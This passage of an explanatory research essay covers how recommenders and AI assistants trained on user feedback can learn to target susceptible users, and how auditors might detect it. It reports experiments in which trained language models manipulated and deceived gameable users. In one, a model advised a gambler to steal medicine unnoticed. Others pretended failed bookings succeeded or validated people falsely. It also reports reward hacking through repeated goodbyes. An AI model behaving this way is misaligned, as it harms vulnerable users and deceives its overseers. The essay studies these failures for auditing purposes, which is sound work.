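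The researchers trained a recommender on five simulated users with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the long-term value of each action. Each user received 30 articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. The strongly left-wing user, for example, started with a 40 percent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking any other. Based on research into social media, the researchers programmed the simulated users to become more partisan when they received articles from the opposing side. No click probability could rise above 75 percent.

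The recommender learned a three-phase strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their leanings. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked, and spent the second half showing them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. A rough calculation shows how this can increase total clicks. Thirty left-wing articles at a 40 percent click rate bring 12 clicks. If eight right-wing articles were enough to reach the cap, they would bring about one click, and the 22 left-wing articles that followed would bring 16 or 17.

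The recommender mirrored this strategy for right-wing users, but it mostly showed centrist articles to the centrist user, whom the built-in effect could not polarise. It had thus learned to use the early articles to distinguish users by their susceptibility to being changed, and it did the same with simulated users who had not appeared in training.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also found that a much simpler recommender earned similar rewards. It chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had done best. They take this to mean that the harmful strategy was unnecessary. That seems to give the simple recommender slightly too much credit, because its random phase also showed partisan users some opposing articles, which polarised them by chance.

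### Penalising shifts outside a safe region

Before deploying a recommender, a company could try to predict how it would change users' preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose learning to predict this from records of what past users saw and chose. Their model estimates a user's current preferences from that history, predicts the next choice, adds the predicted choice to the history and repeats. Running the model with a new recommender's selections forecasts how that recommender would change people's preferences.

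Deciding which changes are bad is harder. The researchers avoid defining good preferences and instead name two paths that they trust somewhat. On one, the user keeps her initial preferences. On the other, her preferences develop as they would if a recommender showed her random items, which they call a natural shift. They then train the recommender to choose items that score well by all three standards:

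objective = engagement by current preferences + engagement by initial preferences + engagement by natural preferences

A recommender that wins engagement only by changing its users' preferences scores badly on the last two terms. The researchers tested this on simulated users whose behaviour was more predictable when they had certain tastes, which gave the recommender an incentive to push users toward those tastes. The table shows the results when training and scoring used the simulated users' true preferences.

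| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, systems that pursued long-term engagement ended up giving users recommendations they would earlier have found worthless. Systems that pursued only immediate engagement did this less, but still did it. The penalty largely solved the problem but reduced engagement by 30 percent. The paper describes this loss as slight, but a company might well refuse to accept it.

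The method also worked when the researchers replaced the true preferences with their learned model of users, although that model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's total score as 7.17, when the true total was 3.36. The penalised recommender still ranked far ahead, with an estimated total of 15.15 and a true total of 15.52. An auditor could perhaps trust such a model to rank two recommenders, but not to measure how much harm one of them does.

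### Evidence from real platforms

People may be harder to change than these simulated users. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three, participants watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage, choosing each from four recommendations. A slanted algorithm mostly offered videos that agreed with the last one watched, and a balanced algorithm offered two from each side. In the fourth, participants watched a fixed sequence that either stayed at one level of extremity or grew more extreme.

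The recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarising effect on their opinions. This is good evidence that a single session of slanted recommendations does not radicalise large numbers of people. But sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects of long exposure or on a small susceptible group. The possible effect on a small group matters more here because a susceptibility model would concentrate on those people.

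A longer experiment on a live platform did find an effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned nearly 5,000 active American users of X to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased users' engagement and made some of their opinions more conservative. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The switch had no detectable effect on which party they identified with.

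Moving people in the other direction had no comparable effect. That may explain why earlier experiments found no effect from switching off the algorithm on Meta's platforms. If an algorithm has already changed someone's opinions and the accounts they follow, switching it off doesn't undo the change.

Even the X result is not evidence of user tampering, because opinions moved on average in one direction, as they might if the algorithm showed everyone more conservative posts. Tampering requires that the algorithm chose those posts because of their effect on users' later preferences. A platform could look for this by randomly assigning people to a recommender trained on immediate clicks or to one trained on engagement over several months, then showing both groups the same random selection of items. If the second group's choices had become narrower or easier to predict, the platform would have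 reason to suspect tampering. If a large trial found no difference, even among heavy users, the simulations would look much less relevant to real platforms.

### What carries over to assistants

An assistant's developer can vary presentations and record users' reactions much as Netflix does, and their training methods are becoming more alike. *GenPage* (2026) describes a Netflix model that generates a whole homepage token by token, as a language model writes a reply. Its developers refined it with reinforcement learning against a reward model, which predicts how users will engage with a page. This made the homepages more diverse even though the objective did not include diversity, so optimising for engagement need not narrow what people see.

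The largest difference is that a recommender receives each user's identity and viewing history, while an assistant may have only the text of the current conversation. The assistant would have to infer from a few sentences whether it is talking to someone like the dependent user, so it would be more likely to learn how people who write in a certain way respond than how a particular person does.

The other difference is that an assistant composes its replies instead of choosing from a menu. Netflix can show one picture to thousands of people and count the plays, but hardly any long reply occurs twice, so an assistant could learn only from features that replies share, such as warmth or bluntness. Kong and colleagues faced a version of this problem with new pictures, which had no record of plays. Adding a description of each picture's content and pooling data from different parts of the screen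 significantly improved the live results only when done together. A language model starts with both advantages, because it processes the content of every reply and one model learns from all conversations. If it learned that a certain kind of user rewards reassurance about a business plan, it might apply the lesson to a medical question without further training.

Composed replies also make the system harder to check. An old reply would almost never exactly match a new one, so to use replay, an auditor would first have to sort replies into framings and log how often the assistant used each. The safe-shift penalty needs adapting as well, since random replies would not show how users' preferences develop naturally. A better comparison might be how those preferences develop with an assistant that gives everyone the neutral framing.

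Finally, a recommender's model of its users is easy to inspect. An engineer at Netflix can swap one member's history for another's and read the predicted reward for every picture. An assistant normally outputs only its reply, so researchers would have to look for any such predictions in its behaviour or activations.

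## Find out when training rewards telling users apart

An assistant is more likely to contain such predictions if its training rewarded them. Matching the framing to the user raised approval by 12.5 points in the earlier calculation, but that assumed equal numbers of dependent and independent users. If only a few users are dependent, training might reward either being candid with everyone or treating those few differently.

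### Three policies for a mixed population

A policy is a rule for choosing replies. Suppose a share p of users react like the dependent user in the invented table, and the rest react like the independent one. A targeting policy validates the dependent users and is candid with everyone else. The average chances of approval are:

always candid = 0.50p + 0.70(1 − p) = 0.70 − 0.20p

always validating = 0.85p + 0.45(1 − p) = 0.45 + 0.40p

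targeting = 0.85p + 0.70(1 − p) = 0.70 + 0.15p

| Dependent users | Always candid | Always validating | Targeting | Targeting's lead over the better of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 69.6% | 45.8% | 70.3% | 0.7 points |
| 10% | 68.0% | 49.0% | 71.5% | 3.5 points |
| 25% | 65.0% | 55.0% | 73.8% | 8.8 points |
| 50% | 60.0% | 65.0% | 77.5% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 54.0% | 77.0% | 82.0% | 5.0 points |

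Flattering only dependent users can win more approval than always being candid, even when they are far too few for flattering everyone to do so. If p is the share of users who are dependent, flattering only them raises approval by 0.35p compared with always being candid. Flattering everyone raises approval only when 0.60p is more than 0.25, which means p above about 0.42. With 2 percent dependent users, flattering only them would add 0.7 points of approval, while flattering everyone would lower approval by about 24 points.

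This assumes that the policy recognises every dependent user. In practice, it can only estimate how likely someone is to be one. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, describe this situation mathematically. The user's type is hidden, the assistant's estimate of it changes with each message, and the expected reward for a reply is its average over the possible types, weighted by that estimate. If b is the estimated probability that this user is dependent, validation pays when:

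b × 0.35 > (1 − b) × 0.25

This again gives a threshold of 0.42, now for the estimate for a single user. When 25 percent of users are dependent, a cue must be at least 2.1 times as common among dependent users as among independent ones to raise the estimate above the threshold. The required ratio rises to 6.4 when 10 percent are dependent and to 35 when 2 percent are. Targeting a rare group therefore requires very strong cues, or several weaker ones together.

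Without any cue to distinguish users, the policy has to treat them all alike. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the learner's input. Its hypothetical example is a college admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most customers prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less, which harms the students who need it.

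They also prove that the outcome depends on the kind of feedback. A system that learns from numerical ratings averages them. One that learns in the standard way from comparisons between pairs of replies ranks each reply by how often people prefer it, regardless of how strongly. With only two framings, this amounts to a majority vote. If 45 percent of users were dependent, training on ratings would favour validating everyone, while training on comparisons would favour candour.

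### Targeting 2 percent of users

The founding experiment on targeting gave the model strong cues for telling users apart. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. They used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which uses single replies marked good or bad. This suits thumbs-up data because users rarely compare two replies to the same message.

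In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers marked the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on those, and used the updated model in the next round. They stopped when the ratings levelled off. No opening situation appeared twice in a run, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising individual users.

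The experiment had four environments:

| Environment | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A user tells a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as gambling or drinking | Encourage the urge |
| Booking-assistance | The booking tool always fails, and the user can't see the error | Pretend the booking worked, or steer the user away from booking |
| Action-advice | A user wonders whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
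| Political-questions | A user asks a politically loaded question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At first, every simulated user was gameable, and the harmful behaviours appeared within a few rounds. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medicine from work and selling it to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory so nobody would notice.

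The researchers then mixed gameable and non-gameable users in therapy-talk. The chatbot received notes, supposedly from earlier sessions, which described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. The two groups also rated replies differently. In conversations about overspending, for example, gameable users wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision, and the others wanted it to tell them not to overspend. This training environment has essentially the same structure as the invented table.

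Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful replies while treating the rest appropriately. A post also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* adds that the harm to gameable users hardly depended on their share, and suggests that the number of examples matters more than the percentage. Each round had thousands of conversations, so 2 percent would still provide dozens of examples. The notes also separated the two groups almost perfectly, which easily satisfies the 35-to-1 requirement.

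### Weaker and stranger cues

Telling a model that a user is gullible comes close to telling it whom to exploit. Williams and colleagues therefore tried four other ways to distinguish gameable users, who made up half of the population, from the rest.

One version removed the notes but left fairly clear signs in the user's opening message. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" had initially made it more careful. In a harder version, the two groups' messages looked much alike. The model struggled to tell the groups apart when it gave only one reply, but had no trouble when it gave two.

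In another version, the opening messages were identical, so the model could learn a user's type only from later messages. It gave harmful replies in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of conversations with other users. With such weak cues, the result fell between targeting and a threshold shift, and some users received harmful replies that they would not have rewarded.

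In the last version, the notes didn't mention gullibility, but gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, again faster than in the original experiment. No stereotype about people who like red could have led it to encourage their gambling, so it must have learned the connection from feedback.

The harmful behaviours also appeared when the researchers trained Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, so they are not unique to Llama. But the 2 percent result comes from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

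### When the assistant can't see what users want

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied the opposite case, in which the policy usually can't tell who wants validation. It used the training environment from *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), earlier work at Tencent. A language model plays users with a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, it updates the user's emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100. The conversation lasts at most ten turns, and the final score determines the reward.

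This environment has 500 user profiles, and Zhang and colleagues found that in 24.6 percent of them, the user privately wants to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with this share left unchanged or set to 0, 12 or 50 percent, for ten runs in total. They used GRPO, a training method in which the model attempts each conversation several times (here four) and higher-scoring attempts are made more likely.

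They tested the models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault. A reply counted as an endorsement if it told the poster they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Two language models labelled the replies. Their labels matched those of two human annotators at least 96 percent of the time on 132 replies about which the annotators agreed.

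The starting model endorsed 34 percent of at-fault posters. Training without validation-seekers left this at 34 to 36 percent, so training on emotional reactions alone did not make the model more lenient. Each 10-point increase in the percentage of validation-seekers in training raised endorsement of at-fault posters by an average of 3.1 points according to one judge and 4.4 according to the other, but runs varied a lot. With 24.6 percent validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty rose by 13 points in one run and 6 in another. With 50 percent, it rose by 11 and 21 points.

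Asking for honesty gave little protection. In some tests, the researchers added a request such as "if I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly". Across the runs at 24.6 and 50 percent, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11.1 points with this request and 12.7 points without it. The request blocked an estimated 13 percent of the rise, with a 95 percent interval from −18 to +34 percent. People who asked for criticism still received more false reassurance because other users had rewarded it.

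Two further checks support the conclusion that the mix of users caused the change. The effect remained when the researchers compared models that had drifted equally far from the starting model. It also remained, though somewhat smaller, when they replaced the emotion score with a rating from a model that read the whole conversation without knowing the user's goal. That rating was not fully independent, because the model could see the user's reactions.

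### A lower bar or worse judgement?

The model might have endorsed more at-fault posters because it could no longer distinguish them from other posters, or it might have distinguished them as well as before but applied a lower threshold for endorsement. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions, can separate these explanations.

Imagine that each post gives the model some amount of evidence that the poster is not at fault. For posters who are not at fault, the amounts form a bell curve. For at-fault posters they form another bell curve of the same width, centred lower. The model endorses a poster whenever the evidence exceeds a fixed bar. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, and the criterion c is the position of the bar relative to the midpoint between them:

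d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of not-at-fault posters the model endorses, and F is the share of at-fault posters it endorses. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0. For the starting model, H is 0.61 and F is 0.34, which gives z(H) = 0.28 and z(F) = −0.41. So d′ = 0.28 + 0.41 = 0.69, and c = −½ (0.28 − 0.41) = 0.07. The model tells the two groups apart only moderately well, and its threshold for endorsing a poster is close to the midpoint between them.

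The last two rows of this table are calculated examples of how endorsement of at-fault posters could rise to 52 percent.

| | Not-at-fault posters endorsed | At-fault posters endorsed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 61% | 34% | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Lower bar, same discrimination | 77% | 52% | 0.69 | −0.39 |
| Worse discrimination | 61% | 52% | 0.23 | −0.16 |

The results resembled those expected from a lower bar. For a 50-point increase in the share of validation-seekers, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the threshold, c, fell by 0.46 according to one judge and 0.69 according to the other. The estimates for d′ rose slightly, by 0.12 and 0.06. The trained model could still distinguish the groups, but it told more people in both that they had done nothing wrong. Teaching such a model more about fault would not correct this, because training had changed its threshold, not its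 knowledge of fault.

d′ measures how differently the model treats people who were at fault and people who weren't. Targeting depends on how differently it treats people based on whether they reward validation, so a high d′ doesn't show that the model targets anyone.

### Stating the goal turns the shift into targeting

The researchers repeated the training with the 24.6 percent mix but stated each user's goal, either in the model's instructions or in the user's first message. This time, the model mostly targeted users who wanted validation, endorsing at least 96 percent of them whether or not they were at fault. When users had a different goal, it endorsed at-fault posters less often than the starting model did, by 5 to 31 percentage points according to one judge.

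Telling the model what users wanted therefore protected most people who didn't want validation, but it made the replies even less reliable for those who did. Endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty was still about 3 points above the starting model's level.

The original version hid users' goals fairly well. When the researchers tried to identify a user's goal from the opening message, they achieved a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each type of user) of 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing between two types. If the accuracy was the same for both types, an opening that looked like a validation-seeker's would raise the probability that the user was one from 24.6 percent to about 36 percent, still below the invented table's threshold of 42 percent.

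In a single run, Zhang and colleagues marked users with an arbitrary tag instead of stating their goals, and the model did not learn to target. But the model also settled into a different way of earning reward, so the run doesn't show that cues must have a meaning for targeting to emerge. Targeting did emerge from red and blue preferences in the favourite-colour experiment, which used a different training method and an even mix of users. To explain the difference, researchers would need to vary one of these factors at a time.

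### Why the bar fell below 42 percent

In the invented table, validating everyone loses approval unless at least 42 percent of users are dependent. Yet the bar fell with 24.6 percent validation-seekers, and even in the single run with 12 percent. One likely reason is that other users often mind validation less than the independent user in the table does. The break-even share is:

break-even share = loss among other users / (loss among other users + gain among validation-seekers)

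With the table's figures, the break-even share is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.35), or 42 percent. If validation lowered approval among other users by only 5 points, it would be 12.5 percent. The drop in approval probably differs between conversations, since a user may not mind undeserved reassurance about a quarrel over dishes but resent it about a divorce. As the share of validation-seekers grows, validation raises average approval in more kinds of conversation, so the bar falls gradually instead of all at once at 42 percent.

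The other reason is that training can learn only from replies the model actually tries. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how optimising for a reward changes the frequency of a behaviour. When the optimisation is weak, the formula for validation is approximately:

change in validation rate ≈ β × q(1 − q) × (average reward for validating − average reward for candour)

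Here β is the strength of the optimisation and q is how often the starting model validates. The term q(1 − q) is largest when the model uses both kinds of reply equally often and close to zero when it almost always uses one.

Suppose the model validates dependent users half the time and independent users 95 percent of the time, and that any change with one group carries over fully to the other. The pressure towards validation is then proportional to p × 0.25 × 0.35, and the pressure towards candour to (1 − p) × 0.0475 × 0.25. These are equal at p = 0.12. If dependent users make up between 12 and 42 percent of all users, training would therefore push towards validation at first, even though always being candid would earn more approval. This is because the model would seldom give independent users the candour they would reward.

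Zhang and colleagues observed something like this. Their model rarely produced replies that challenged the user, so the reward seldom discouraged endorsement as it spread. During training, endorsement of users who wanted reflection or analysis rose from 71 to 92 percent. A developer could test this explanation by making the model produce a candid reply in every group of attempts. If the bar then stayed at 24.6 percent, the missing candid replies would be the likely cause. If it still fell, the users' leniency would explain more.

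### How far the results carry over to real assistants

Language models played all the users in both experiments, following instructions about what to reward, so the users probably differed more, and more consistently, than real people do. Williams and colleagues respond that their result matters as long as a small minority of real users sometimes reward harmful replies. Such a minority does seem enough to create an incentive, but that doesn't show that a model would learn to act on it in training. Real users may react rarely and inconsistently, which would leave far fewer useful examples than dozens in every round.

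Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF taught models to mislead human evaluators, though this evidence does not concern targeting. Publicly released models offer another rough check. Zhang and colleagues compared six models trained for empathy with the models they were trained from, and five had become more likely to endorse at-fault posters who asked for honesty. The researchers had preregistered a prediction for two of the six, and it held for only one. The released models also differed from their starting models in training data, reward and method, so the mix of users may not explain the change.

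Both studies used models that are small and old by current standards, and it isn't clear which way this biases the results. A stronger model might be better at resisting obviously harmful requests, but it might also infer more about users from the same messages, which would make targeting easier. Training that makes a 7-billion-parameter model more willing to behave harmfully toward all users could therefore lead a larger model to target some of them. Rerunning the hidden-goal experiment on a series of larger models would test this. The prediction would be wrong if the difference between replies to validation-seekers and replies to other users did not grow with model size.

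The conversations were short too. Williams and colleagues trained on one or two replies at a time, because training on conversations of up to ten steps proved unstable. Zhang and colleagues trained on longer conversations but tested single replies. A real assistant may have months of conversations with a user, or a memory of those conversations. The therapy chatbot's notes partly simulated what an assistant might learn this way, so the planted cues are less artificial than they look. But real histories would contain many irrelevant details, and any signs of susceptibility might be faint.

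Standard benchmarks barely detected the changes in either study, so a developer can't treat scores on them as evidence that its own training caused no similar changes. The first study's attempts to prevent the harm were only partly successful.

### When a susceptibility model would be useful

Training rewards targeting only if users differ, the model has cues to those differences, and the reward reflects the preferences of the user in the conversation. Thumbs-up data from users easily meets the last condition. Ratings from paid annotators usually don't, because the model has no information about the person who will rate its reply, so it can learn only what pleases annotators on average.

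Wan and colleagues trained a tutor on simulated students who each had one of two learning styles, with a reward that ignored learning style. The tutor did not learn to find out which style a student had. When the researchers added a reward for making the student's style easier to predict from the conversation, the tutor learned to ask about it in its first message. Ordinary approval training could also encourage such questions, if knowing the answer raised later approval by more than asking lowered it.

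Even when targeting raises approval, a simple reflex may capture most of the benefit. Suppose one dependent user in five is like the woman who is tired of reassurance, with a susceptibility to validation of −0.10. Compared with always being candid, the reflex "if the user sounds dependent, validate" raises approval by an average of 26 points per dependent user, with +35 for four users and −10 for the fifth. A policy that also recognised the exceptions would gain 28. If a quarter of all users are dependent, the reflex adds 6.5 points of approval overall, and replacing it with a susceptibility model adds only another 0.5.

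A susceptibility model has a larger advantage over a reflex when a trait predicts susceptibility poorly. If half of dependent users disliked validation as much as the independent user does, the reflex would gain only 5 points per dependent user, while a policy that recognised the exceptions would gain 17.5. A susceptibility model might also be useful when an assistant chooses among many framings for many kinds of people, because learning to predict approval could be easier than learning a separate reflex for each combination.

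Neither experiment required a model to predict how users would react. In therapy-talk, users described in their notes as gullible wanted validation, and those described as independent didn't. When Zhang and colleagues stated the users' goals, the model could infer from each goal what that user would reward. A simple rule linking the notes or goals to a type of reply could therefore have produced the targeting in both studies. Some of the first study's models mentioned users' traits in their written reasoning, but such reasoning may not reflect how a model chose its reply. Neither team examined its models' activations, so nobody knows whether the trained models represented how a user would react to each framing or had only learned which users to validate.

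## Inspect the training signal of a real assistant

Before examining a model's activations, an auditor can ask its developer whether training met the conditions under which telling users apart increases reward. The answers can help establish whether training could have produced a susceptibility model, but not whether the assistant has one.

| Question for the developer | What the answer implies |
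|---|---|
| Does any reward come from the user in the conversation? | If only paid raters supply it, the model can learn what pleases raters on average but gains little from telling users apart. |
| What does the model see about that user during training? | It can learn to target users only by cues that appear in training alongside their reactions. |
| Does the reward cover one reply or several weeks? | A reward for one reply favours whatever pleases immediately. A reward for coming back can also favour dependence. |
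| Which users react? | Users who never react have no influence on which framing wins. |
| Does the reward model have a separate variable for each user? | If so, the developer has already built a model of individual preferences, and an auditor can examine it directly. |

### The GPT-4o update

Early assistants learned mostly from a few paid raters. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) notes that five contractors supplied half of the data for one OpenAI project and roughly 20 workers supplied 80 percent for one Anthropic project.

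Developers have since used ordinary users' reactions too. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

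In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on April 29, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer explanation on May 2, it said it believed that several changes, including the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The two explanations differ on how new the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback was. In the first, OpenAI described training its models on such feedback as normal practice. In the second, it said the update had introduced an additional reward based on it. OpenAI did not compare the update with a version trained without this feedback in either explanation, so its view that the reward probably amplified the flattery remains a judgement.

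OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. Its automated behaviour tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in a live trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no dedicated release test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had reacted well. It has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when live trials look good.

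A live trial that averages over users would miss targeting too. In the invented population where 2 percent of users were dependent, targeting them raised average approval by 0.7 points, which would look like a small improvement.

None of this shows that GPT-4o distinguished between users, because a model that had become readier to please everyone could have caused the same complaints. OpenAI could check by grouping the trial's conversations by signs of dependence in the user's messages, then comparing how much validation increased in each group. A similar increase in every group would suggest a general shift. A much larger increase among dependent users would suggest targeting, though those users may also ask more questions that invite validation.

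### Meta's predictor of "Love" reactions

Meta has published much more detail about a reward of this kind. People using its Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, called a Love Reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected a million replies, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation and a label for whether the user had given a heart. Only about 0.1 percent of replies receive a heart, so they raised that share to 10 percent in their data.

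They then trained a small language model to predict the probability of a heart, which they called P[Love]. They used P[Love], alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety, to train the much larger Llama 3 70B. The large model generated four replies to each prompt, and the researchers trained it on the highest-scoring one. They compared three versions in a live trial, with at least a million prompts for each.

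| Weight on P[Love] | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Even the 28 percent rise means only about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The smaller gain is less certain than its p-value of 0.034 suggests. Han and colleagues calculated that p-value as if every prompt were independent, but they had randomly assigned users, who can each send many prompts.

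The spread of "bye" is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developer wanted. Users often give a heart to a friendly goodbye, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily trained version said goodbye repeatedly to someone typing gibberish. In another example, a trained model answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. These replies look like a crude habit and give no sign that the model was predicting what each user wanted.

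Other results could fit targeting. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The model may have given its warmest replies in those conversations, or it may have become warmer everywhere and people liked the warmth most there. Han and colleagues reported how reactions changed in each kind of conversation, but we would need to know how the replies changed to tell these explanations apart.

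P[Love] might itself contain a susceptibility model. An auditor could have it score a candid reply and a validating reply to the same conversation, then check whether the difference between the scores varies between users. Its published accuracy can't be used to tell, because the replies compared came from different conversations. P[Love] scores a reply that received a heart above one that didn't about 85 percent of the time, but it could do that well just by recognising people who give hearts to almost anything.

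Han and colleagues tested whether a model trained on separate conversations can rank two replies to the same message. It was only 3 percent less accurate than a model trained on pairs. However, they made the separate conversations by keeping one reply from each pair at random, so the labels could not reflect differences in how easily people are pleased, which can affect real hearts.

### What the model sees about the user

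An earlier system at Chai, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, used less of the conversation than P[Love], which used ten turns. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a chatbot that wrote four possible replies to each message. A separate reward model, trained to predict outcomes such as whether the user would keep talking, picked the one to send.

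The reward model received the last 256 tokens of the conversation, perhaps 200 words. Doubling that limit did not make conversations detectably longer (a change of −0.11 percent, plus or minus 1.28), so including more of what the user had said apparently did little to help this small model.

Chai's reward model chose replies during conversations, and the chatbot itself did not learn from users' reactions. If any part of the system learned to predict users' susceptibility from those reactions, it was the reward model, and an auditor who probed only the chatbot would have missed it.

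OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a 2026 memory system that works through a user's past ChatGPT conversations in the background and writes memories from them, including implicit preferences. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, OpenAI's score for how well ChatGPT follows users' preferences rose from 55.3 percent in 2025 to 71.3 percent in 2026. Users can read and correct a summary of the memories. A line such as "responds well to encouragement" would be worth asking about, but its absence would reveal little about what the model infers from the memories.

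A model can learn to use memories to target users only if it sees those memories while training on the same users' reactions. OpenAI said in 2025 that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not say whether the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data included users' memories, so an auditor would need to ask.

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, confirms that the company trains on ChatGPT conversations unless users opt out, and says that it first reduces the amount of personal information in its training data. Deleting names and addresses would still leave many signs of susceptibility, such as repeated requests for reassurance.

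### One reply or several weeks

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if people tire of flattery. But the dependent user may come back every day for reassurance, and rewarding return visits would then reinforce the assistant's tendency to provide it.

OpenAI has been clearer about time spent than about return visits. Its *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) plays down time spent and clicks as measures of success, but adds that the company pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026) goes further, stating that the company does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

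A promise about time doesn't rule out training for return visits, which a company could do without making conversations much longer. In Chai's 30-day trial, choosing replies that users were less likely to regenerate lengthened conversations by only 3.6 percent but increased retention, the share of users still active on day 30, by 24.7 percent. Choosing replies likely to keep people talking lengthened conversations by 23.6 percent but increased retention by only 12.1 percent. OpenAI has not said that it trains for return visits.

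The Decoder relayed a report by The Information that engagement measures were taking precedence in OpenAI's post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. It pointed to ChatGPT's tendency to end replies with several follow-up suggestions. This is weak evidence of training for engagement, since paid raters might like the suggestions too. In Meta's trial, by contrast, training on users' heart reactions halved the number of follow-up questions.

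Advertising gives OpenAI another reason to want people to use ChatGPT more. The company says that ads do not influence answers, and it planned to place them below the answer and choose them partly based on the current conversation. A columnist in Advisor Perspectives (2026) doubted that OpenAI's pledge on time spent would last. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *OpenAI's New Business Model*, points out that without access to the training data or fine-tuning process, users can't check whether advertising has subtly changed the answers. Checking for targeting requires the same access, so an auditor needs the training records as well as the company's promises.

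The auditor should also ask how the developer chooses which version to release. Han and colleagues suggest using P[Love] to screen new models, because its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts across ten earlier models. Choosing among a few finished models provides far less information than training on a million replies, so it is unlikely to create fine distinctions between users, but it could favour a model that had already learned them.

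### Which users react

Users who react may differ greatly from users as a whole. Meta found that heart reactions clustered in conversations about emotional bonding, recommendations and personal writing. If 5 percent of users were dependent and reacted ten times as often as everyone else, they would supply about 34 percent of all reactions. An auditor who knew only their share of users would badly underestimate their influence.

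*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025. Many people found ChatGPT's flattery irritating, while people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often sought affirmation. Because users differ in this way, an assistant could win more approval by flattering selectively than by flattering everyone. But people who post about flattery aren't a random sample, so we can't tell from the study how large each group is.

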